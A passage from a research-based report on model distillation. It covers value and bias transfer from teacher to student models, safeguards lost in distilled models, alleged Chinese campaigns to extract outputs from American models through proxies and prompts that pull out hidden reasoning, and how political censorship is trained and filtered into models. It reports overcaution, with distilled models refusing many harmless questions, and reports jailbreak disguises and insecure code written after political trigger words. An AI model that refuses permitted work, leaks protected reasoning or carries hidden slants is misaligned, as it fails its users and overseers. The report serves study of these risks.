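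Researchers disagree about how robust the number effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA adapter), while Tang and colleagues still observed it in Pythia. Llama models seem resistant. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports very little change in two Llama-3 students, even though its method could roughly reconstruct the teacher's hidden instruction from the same data. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that part of the signal depends on how a particular model represents the trait internally, so it works less reliably on another model.

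Laboratories, however, distil models from ordinary answers rather than lists of numbers, and ordinary answers leave more room for a teacher's habits. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of Llama-3.1-8B teachers to favour opposite sides on survey questions that divide Americans by party, education or religion. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from standard tests of common sense, exam knowledge or arithmetic, and the researchers fine-tuned small Qwen, Llama and OLMo students on those answers. In every combination, the students of the two opposing teachers differed in the expected direction on the survey questions. The effect was weakest, but still present, in the Qwen student, the only case that paired an American teacher with a Chinese base model.

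Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found something similar for attitudes to harm. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of human harm to achieve an operational goal and one to avoid it. Both versions then answered science and reasoning questions, and only correct answers went into the students' training data. In the test, students acted as an agent that must choose between its goal and someone's safety.

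| Student | Avoids harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher | Avoids harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B (from the American company IBM) | 51.5% | 28.1% |

With teachers built on a model from the French company Mistral, the differences were smaller and nearly vanished in Granite. Tang and Yen traced part of the signal to the roughly 2% of positions in the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these positions out of training cut the gap by 59% in Granite and 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. A distiller could not easily do the same, because finding the positions requires running two contrasting versions of the teacher.

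Rewriting the answers does not reliably help either. Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the science answers, and a gap remained in every combination they tried. Some of the paraphrasing models also introduced their own shifts in the students' behaviour. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher with a preference for a particular animal paraphrase text, and found that the student's preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. In the example of the 100,000 answers, a laboratory that uses a foreign model to rewrite the 2,000 political ones would control their content but might still import some of that model's leanings.

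These experiments probably overstate what happens in commercial practice. The researchers gave their teachers strong, one-sided leanings and compared students of opposite teachers, which makes a small influence easy to detect. Two students can also differ without either fully adopting its teacher's views. Some kinds of later training can change the result. Liu and colleagues showed that further ordinary fine-tuning on evenly mixed opinions could bring even a strongly partisan model back to balance. Preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, barely changed such a model's leaning when the mixture was even. In Tang and Yen's experiment, preference training on safety made all the students more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than students of the original Qwen model.

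### Abilities that distillation leaves behind

A student is less likely to learn what its teacher keeps out of its answers. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using models that had been through unlearning, a process meant to remove an ability. Unlearning usually hides the ability without erasing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used unlearning to suppress the Korean. As expected, the suppressed model quickly relearned Korean when they fine-tuned it on Korean text. They then trained a new model with random starting weights to match the suppressed model's outputs. The new model acquired the English but learned Korean much more slowly when fine-tuned, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. Another experiment,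 which kept addition and subtraction and suppressed multiplication and division, gave similar results.

The random starting weights were essential. Lee and colleagues also trained the original bilingual model to imitate one that had never seen Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, because its weights retained knowledge of the language that no longer showed in its outputs.

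This suggests that a student trained from scratch would learn the values its teacher expresses but not those that further training has suppressed. For example, if Perplexity's training merely hid some of R1's political habits in R1 1776, a fresh student of R1 1776 might well be free of them. But this may not hold for values, because Lee and colleagues tested only abilities, and subliminal learning shows that outputs can carry more than they appear to. Another reason for caution is *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), which studied a different kind of bias. It found that when teachers had been trained not to rely on misleading patterns in data, their students often relied on those patterns more than the teachers did.

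A commercial distiller rarely starts from random weights. It usually fine-tunes a model like Qwen or Llama, which keeps its own knowledge and any political slant until later training changes them.

### Safeguards in distilled models

Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards combines two possibilities. The student may fail to learn the teacher's refusals, and it may also lose refusals it already had.

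There is good evidence that a student can lose some of its tendency to refuse harmful requests during distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small models from larger members of the same families, using only harmless instructions. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the rate at which Google's Gemma student complied rose from 16% to 51%. On another, the Llama student's rate rose from 12% to 40% and the Qwen student's from 18% to 31%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher raised Gemma's rate to 53%, so much of the increase seems to come from any further training that includes no refusals, rather than from the teacher. Formatting also mattered. Without the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the model's, distillation raised Gemma's rate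 only to 19%.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested something closer to what Anthropic describes. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, without access to its weights. The student gave unsafe replies to 86% of a set of dangerous medical requests, compared with 46% for the original Llama. But Meditron itself gave unsafe replies to 66%, so it had few safeguards to pass on, and the result is weak evidence about a teacher with stronger safeguards, such as Claude.

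DeepSeek's six R1 students are a better test, because DeepSeek released them for general use. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 went through safety training, but DeepSeek documents none for the students. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest Llama student refused almost all of a standard set of harmful requests before the researchers tampered with it. This suggests that distillation can pass on safeguards, although the student may have kept some of those refusals from Meta, since it started from a version of Llama that already had safety training.

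In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the state-owned telecom operator China Unicom tested all six students on a Chinese safety benchmark and compared each with an instruction-trained version of Qwen or Llama. Four of the six were worse at recognising risky content, and the average fell by about two points. On questions that a model should refuse, the share of harmful answers was lower in four students and higher in two.

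The smaller Llama student is the most informative of the six. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The student refused 59% of the risky questions, compared with 61% for Meta's version, and gave slightly fewer harmful answers. However, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives the student's starting point as plain Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks Meta's safety training. If that is right, the student most likely learned to refuse from R1's answers.

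Students can also become too cautious. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while ordinary instruction-trained models refused 0.5%. The same students produced about twice as many stereotypes in reply to harmless prompts, but leaked less private information in most tests.

Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for a lab that copies only technical answers and does no safety training of its own, but it does not hold for distillation in general. None of these studies tested a student of Claude.

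### Whether R1's censorship reached its students

Little of R1's political censorship passed to the same six models. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censors and three other models treat as harmless, then put them to each student. Each student censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or about 15 to 30 questions. Most of these concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. The students usually wrote some reasoning before refusing, which R1 does not do when it censors.

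In an experiment by the same researchers, 30 answers about Taiwan were enough to make a student model censor its answers. R1's censorship could therefore easily have passed to these models if their training data had contained much of it. The 800,000 examples probably contained very little, although Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that they included a few censored answers.

The low figure does not rule out a political effect. It counts only refusals and stock answers in praise of China, so it would miss a milder slant in an otherwise normal answer. The questions were also all in English. Qiu and colleagues mention another study that found a much higher rate of censorship in the Qwen students on similar topics.

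Zhang and colleagues' results in Chinese may contain a trace of the teacher's values. The largest Llama student refused 81% of the risky questions in their benchmark's "violation of values" category, up from 72% for the Llama model it started from. The benchmark's areas match those of China's safety standard, so this category presumably corresponds to violations of core socialist values. Those violations range from subversion to pornography, so the published figures do not show whether the student had learned to refuse any political questions.

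## How Chinese laboratories have collected answers from American models

In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Most of the evidence comes from the American companies, which can see the requests sent to their models but usually not what happens to the answers. Some Chinese research papers provide part of this missing information by describing in detail how models were trained on answers from American models.

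### The accusations and their figures

OpenAI made the year's first accusation on 12 February, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of using new, disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI traced most such activity to China and occasionally some to Russia.

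Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude. In June, Anthropic wrote to the Senate about a campaign by operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts that campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts.

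On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, covers seven laboratories. It leaves out StepFun and adds the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime.

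The table gives Anthropic's counts. The daily averages are simple divisions, and they assume that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

| Laboratory | When Anthropic reported it | Period covered | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | – |
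| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

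The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are misleading on their own. Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast. Alibaba's two figures cannot be added because both include the weeks from 1 May to 5 June. DeepSeek's increase from 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million in two weeks could mean that it collected far more, that Anthropic got better at detecting it, or both. Anthropic gave no September counts for MiniMax or SenseTime.

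The advisory gives only a rough scale, billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, but it lists the American models involved. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, DeepSeek used four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini and one of Grok, while Moonshot used 18 American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that StepFun sought reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026, and that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

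Anthropic's report does not support one of the accusations in the agencies' advisory. Caixin Global says the agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes came from Zhipu. The agencies may have had other evidence.

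### How the laboratories got access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the laboratories mostly went through proxy services, which resell access to models in places or to customers that the provider excludes. Anthropic says these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

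Some laboratories collected answers to other people's requests. Proxy services and other intermediaries often keep copies of their users' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime trained on conversations bought this way. It also says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, not even MiniMax's, so Anthropic infers that it was set up to collect conversations.

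According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools. Xiaomi answered customers with its own model, then ran the saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek's customers probably didn't know their requests were being forwarded, and it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. The forwarded material included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military.

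If this account is right, some people who chose a Chinese model got answers reflecting an American model's values. Anyone who tested Kimi's political slant through Moonshot's own service during those ten days may also have been measuring Claude's. Researchers who download a model's weights and run them on their own computers avoid this problem.

Customers may ask about anything, including politics, health and the law, so Claude's answers to them are more likely than its answers to mathematics problems to contain opinions and refusals that a student model can learn. DeepSeek would have reduced this effect by selecting coding users.

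### What they asked for

Most of the requests concerned reasoning, programming and tool use (running other software to carry out a task). Moonshot also sought help with computer vision and with models that operate a computer. DeepSeek's requests about politically sensitive subjects are the only non-technical target that Anthropic lists.

Reasoning traces were especially valuable because a student model trained on them can learn the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Anthropic normally gives users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, so several of the laboratories wrote prompts intended to make Claude output the full text. Anthropic says Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and used it to help train three generations of its Qwen models.

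Laboratories also used Claude to grade other models' work. In the February case, DeepSeek had it score answers against lists of criteria so that it could serve as a reward model, which supplies the scores used in reinforcement learning. Suppose a student model writes eight solutions to a programming task. Claude scores them, and training makes the student more likely to write solutions like the ones that scored highest. Claude's preferences therefore shape the student even though it is never trained on text Claude wrote. Those preferences have little to do with values when the criteria concern whether code runs, but they would matter much more if Claude were grading answers for tone or harmfulness.

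Zhipu used Claude to judge answers, write tasks with solutions and clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says Zhipu also tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A teacher model's refusals can therefore limit which skills a student model acquires, even if the student model doesn't acquire the refusals.

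In its February report, Anthropic called it unlikely that students inherit those refusals, and in September it said without qualification that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. It refers to its own research showing that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or computer work even when its training data barely mentions those subjects. That would be evidence that capabilities spread, but a student could have a capability and still refuse to use it, and the report describes no test of refusals.

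### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic has given fairly specific evidence about who sent the requests. In February it said it had linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

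It is harder for a provider to know whether the answers went into training. Anthropic may have had unusually direct evidence in the SenseTime case, because it says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. It says only that Zhipu "likely" used the outputs in training. It explains less about how it knows that the data Alibaba collected went into particular versions of Qwen.

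Outsiders cannot check most of these claims because the requests passed through American companies' systems. SCSP describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The three agencies' support makes the claims more credible, but it is unclear how much of their evidence came from their own intelligence work and how much from the companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic also stand to gain from the accusations. They compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those limits, because Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Critics also point to how American companies got their own training data. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5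 billion. Many people therefore see the complaint as hypocritical, but this has no bearing on whether the accounts belonged to DeepSeek.

### What Chinese documents disclose

Reuters found evidence of distillation that does not depend on the accusers' claims. For a review that AsiaOne published in November 2026, it examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Chinese companies were selling software that automates the process, and specialist workers were preparing the training material.

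In the project described earlier, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers trained Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used these plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

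The languages involved in Alibaba's project matter for values. If a Chinese developer uses an American model to write much of its non-Chinese training material, its own model may give more American answers in those languages. This might contribute to the gap between languages that evaluators have found in other Chinese models, although ordinary web text in each language could produce the same gap.

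A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was economic. A team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then reuses it to train its own system. Reuters also found government documents that encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but none that instruct companies to distil American models. As The Next Web points out, the advisory says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

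Another Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers linked to the Chinese military also use distillation widely, to build small specialised models that run on local computers. The American provider of the teacher model cannot monitor how people use these models, suspend their accounts or filter the answers.

In these documents, the researchers themselves say that they trained on answers from American models, which Anthropic's traffic records usually can't establish. But the projects that Reuters describes in detail are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges, and most of them used models that were no longer the best available. They do not show how much distillation has contributed to a leading Chinese model.

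### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The American agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. A US official familiar with the July talks between the two countries told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing distillation as one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

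Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) is closer to the second view. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She told senators in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation and that it clearly helped, but that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. She said public information did not show how large its role was. Her testimony came before the much larger counts of June and September.

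Those counts do not show how much training material each laboratory obtained, because an exchange can be anything from a one-line reply to a step in a long programming task, and laboratories throw away many answers and use others for testing. Anthropic says most of the 3 million exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over ten days went into cleaning up reasoning collected earlier, so they added few new answers. Proxy traffic is also hard to divide between customers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the same accounts as Alibaba's.

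Still, the laboratories collected enough exchanges to be useful for distillation. DeepSeek trained its six R1 student models on 800,000 examples. If Alibaba kept only 1% of its 151 million exchanges, it would have about 1.5 million. Anthropic says its own experiments significantly improved reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but it does not give the size of the improvements or name the student models.

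The scholars at Fudan University argue that distillation cannot explain the most important Chinese advances. They point to DeepSeek's designs for handling long texts with less computation and for using only part of a model at a time, and attribute much of the progress to good domestic data and better algorithms. They are right that a teacher model's answers do not show how to build a more efficient network. But these designs mainly explain why Chinese models need less computation to run, and distillation could still explain part of how well they solve difficult tasks.

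They also argue, less convincingly, that leading models now improve mostly through reinforcement learning, which copied answers cannot replace. But according to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in reinforcement learning, and Alibaba used it to help build the practice environments. An American model can therefore help train a Chinese one without supplying answers for it to copy.

The timing of China's progress does not fit the official American account very well. SCSP compares each country's best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. It found that the Chinese models trailed by about 26 points in September 2023 and by only about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so the campaigns overlap with only the last few months of that period. The gap then widened to about 9 points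 by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns continued. A later comparison puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163, a gap of 5 points.

This does not rule out a large contribution from distillation. The agencies say R1 itself was trained on distilled data, Chinese developers may have begun earlier than the advisory says, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP itself says that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. A direct test would require training the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without, and only the laboratories have the means to do that.

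The advisory also says that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. That is a fair objection to using the figure as the full price of the model, but it does not show how much worse the model would have been without the data.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, including American ones. The reply does not address Anthropic's figures or the fraudulent accounts. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment.

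In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry also argued that Chinese companies release their models too soon after the leading American ones for distillation to explain them. A short interval does limit how much a laboratory can collect from a new model, but it is weak evidence of independence if MiniMax could redirect its traffic within a day. A laboratory can also use answers from older models.

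The ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models too. The fuller Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), says American companies' own technical reports disclose this, though it names no company. Some American companies share part of the ministry's view. Caixin Global reported that in July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia has its own interest in the matter, since it sells the chips that export controls keep out of China.

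The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, while Anthropic sells access to Claude under terms that bar Chinese companies. The ministry responds that these regional restrictions are unfair and overbearing, and says the US government is using its security agencies to defend a few companies' commercial interests.

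## How a model is trained to follow Chinese political rules

DeepSeek's requests to Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions are the most direct evidence that a Chinese laboratory used a foreign model to add political constraints. Anthropic saw the requests and inferred that DeepSeek wanted the replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

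That is a reasonable guess, since the same campaign also sought reasoning data and grading, but DeepSeek could instead have used the replies to test a model or build a filter. Anthropic published no example of these requests and did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were political. Its wording is also ambiguous, because an "alternative" to a question could mean a harmless answer or a harmless replacement question.

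Claude doesn't have China's political constraints, but it can write training data for them by following instructions. Suppose a developer sends Claude a question with an instruction such as "answer in line with the Chinese government's position", then fine-tunes a student model on the question and answer alone. Because the training data leaves out the instruction, the student learns to give the official position whenever anyone asks the question. It helps if the teacher model has learned the subject well, since a model that has learned a banned fact can more easily write a fluent answer that avoids it.

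### Choosing subjects and writing answers

Chinese laboratories have published little about their political training data, but the methods described in their papers on safety training would also work for political training. One example question is "What is the historical context behind Taiwan's independence movement?"

A developer starts with a list of subjects. China's national standard includes separatism among its 31 risks, so the list would include Taiwan. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how Alibaba's Qwen team turned a list of risks into training data for Qwen3Guard, a model that grades prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team divided its policy into narrow categories, collected a few prompts for each, and had language models write more around keywords, such as "TNT" for explosives. For separatism, the keywords might be "Taiwan independence" and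 the names of Taiwanese politicians.

The team also paired dangerous prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that Qwen3Guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. The Taiwan question could similarly be paired with "What is the historical context behind Brazil's independence movement?"

Next, the developer needs approved answers, which its staff or another model can write. *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, Zhejiang University and Huawei's guide to a modified version of R1, describes a collection of examples in Chinese and English based on Chinese and foreign laws and "core values". Each approved reply comes with a reasoning trace that addresses safety. For the Taiwan question, the trace might include a statement that the subject concerns national territory, and the reply would then give the official position.

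### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

The developer fine-tunes the model on these questions and answers. The earlier experiment with Taiwan answers showed that a few dozen examples can be enough for one subject. Covering many subjects takes more, and the extra training could weaken the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom therefore retrained R1 and its six students on a mix of about 50,000 safety and ordinary reasoning examples. The refusal rate on risky questions rose by about 18 percentage points, with no notable loss in tests of mathematics, science and programming.

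Reinforcement learning with a grader comes next. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a safety grader trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used its graders for general questions during only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could teach the model to exploit their weaknesses.

The scoring formula determines whether the model learns to refuse or to give an approved answer. When the Qwen team rewarded a small model only for answers that Qwen3Guard considered safe, the model refused 96.6% of test prompts, up from 12.9%. A company could not offer such a model in China if it also refused ordinary questions about Chinese politics. The team's other formula uses a second grader's helpfulness score, *h*:

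$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, h) & \text{if the answer or reasoning is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this reward, refusals fell to 5.3%, while an independent grader still judged 98.1% of the answers safe.

Suppose a developer uses the formula with a grader that marks any departure from China's official position on Taiwan as unsafe. The model writes four answers, and DeepSeek's training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely. The helpfulness scores in this example are invented.

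| Answer to the Taiwan question | Helpfulness | Reward | Result after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced history of the movement | 5 | −10 | −1.38 |
| Refusal | −2 | −5 | −0.52 |
| Brief statement of the official position | 3 | 3 | +0.86 |
| Detailed statement of the official position | 4 | 4 | +1.04 |

A balanced history is the most helpful answer but gets the lowest reward. Training pushes the model away from both balanced answers and refusals, and towards a fluent, slanted answer. The Qwen team tested its formula on general harmful prompts, so its results don't show that Alibaba trains political constraints this way.

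A grader can also be stricter about politics than its published rules. Qwen3Guard has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", defined as deliberately spreading demonstrable falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. *TWGuard* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard's strict setting on Taiwanese prompts and found that it flagged 21 harmless ones as unsafe, 18 of them political. One was a request for a neutral analysis, in the voice of Taiwan's president, of the war in Ukraine and what it meant for relations with China. The sample is small, and the study's judgement of what is harmless reflects Taiwanese norms. But anyone can download Qwen3Guard, so a foreign developer who used it as a grader could pass some of this sensitivity on to their own model without training it on a Chinese model's answers.

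### Filters around the finished model

DeepSeek adds another check to its service. The system compares each user's question with a list of keywords and sends matching conversations to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, which reviews them against a set of safety rules. One rule requires responses to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". If the model gave the balanced history of Taiwan's independence movement in response to a question containing a listed keyword, V3 could find a violation and the service could retract the answer.

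In DeepSeek's own test, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised its refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. The test's 1,120 questions cover discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, but have no political category, so these figures don't measure how much political content the filter removes. Alibaba's streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the model generates it, so a service can stop an answer partway through.

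Companies differ in how much they rely on training versus filtering. Naseh and colleagues tested a downloaded copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B on their 10,030 questions that R1 censors. It clearly refused only 13, though that count excludes slanted answers. Alibaba's web version of the same model was much stricter.

### The censorship in R1's weights

R1 is heavily constrained even without a filter. To find questions it censors, Naseh and colleagues identified 96 sensitive categories from an archive of 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o.

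When asked about Taiwan, R1 replied that "Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and praised the Communist Party's leadership. Stock answers like this made up 97.3% of the censored replies and refusals made up 2.7%, so a count of refusals would miss almost all of R1's censorship. R1's reasoning trace was empty in both kinds of reply.

When tested on 30 new questions in each of 96 categories, R1 censored every question in 66 categories. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. The researchers had selected their original 10,030 questions so that R1 censored all of them in English. When they translated these questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

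R1 did not censor its output when asked to summarise or translate texts on the same subjects. Its training therefore seems to have tied the constraint to direct questions rather than to the subjects, as one would expect if the training examples were mostly questions and approved answers.

Comparisons with related models suggest that R1 acquired the constraint during its final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, censored about 13% of the questions, so pretraining cannot explain most of R1's behaviour. R1's six students censored almost none, although DeepSeek apparently trained them on the same 800,000 examples that it used for R1 before the final round. The safety grader in that round scored the reasoning trace as well as the answer, so a trace that recalled banned facts could have lowered the score, and R1 may have learned to leave the trace empty.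 This is only an inference, because DeepSeek does not say whether the grader's guidelines covered politics, and it may have removed political examples before training the students.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on identical political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, which general caution would not explain. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that China's social media censorship similarly removed calls to collective action more consistently than criticism.

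The models were less selective than that system. They refused some criticism that did not involve organising anyone, even though they could tell criticism from mobilisation. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a government can learn about its problems from criticism, while a company that allows it gains little and risks breaking the rules. In Chinese, the models deflected questions more often than they refused them outright. Like Pan and Xu's study, this one cannot show that regulation caused the patterns.

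### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

R1 was already censored, but Huawei and Zhejiang University trained a stricter version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, and released its weights. (China Unicom gave its own retrained R1 the same name.) They generated a safety dataset, fine-tuned R1 on it, applied reinforcement learning and tested the result. Baptista reported for Reuters in September 2025 that Huawei used 1,000 of its own Ascend chips and that DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project.

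Huawei said the model was "nearly 100% successful" against common harmful content, including politically sensitive material. The success rate fell to 40% when testers disguised requests through role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. Huawei reported an overall score of 83%, 8% to 15% better than R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-235B in the same tests. It said the model lost less than 1% of its performance.

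These figures don't measure how well the model follows political rules alone, because the near-perfect rate covers 14 kinds of threat together (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*). The drop to 40% suggests that the training taught the model to recognise the usual form of a forbidden request better than its meaning. The small loss of performance is plausible, since China Unicom also retrained R1 without much harm to its test scores. But an average over standard tests could miss damage that appears only when a prompt mentions a sensitive subject.

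### Insecure code after political words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides evidence of that kind of damage. The American cybersecurity company gave 50 programming tasks to R1 and changed only the description of the customer in the system instructions, for example to a financial institution based in Taiwan. It tried 121 descriptions and ran each task five times with each one. Another language model then graded the security of the code.

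R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added description, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

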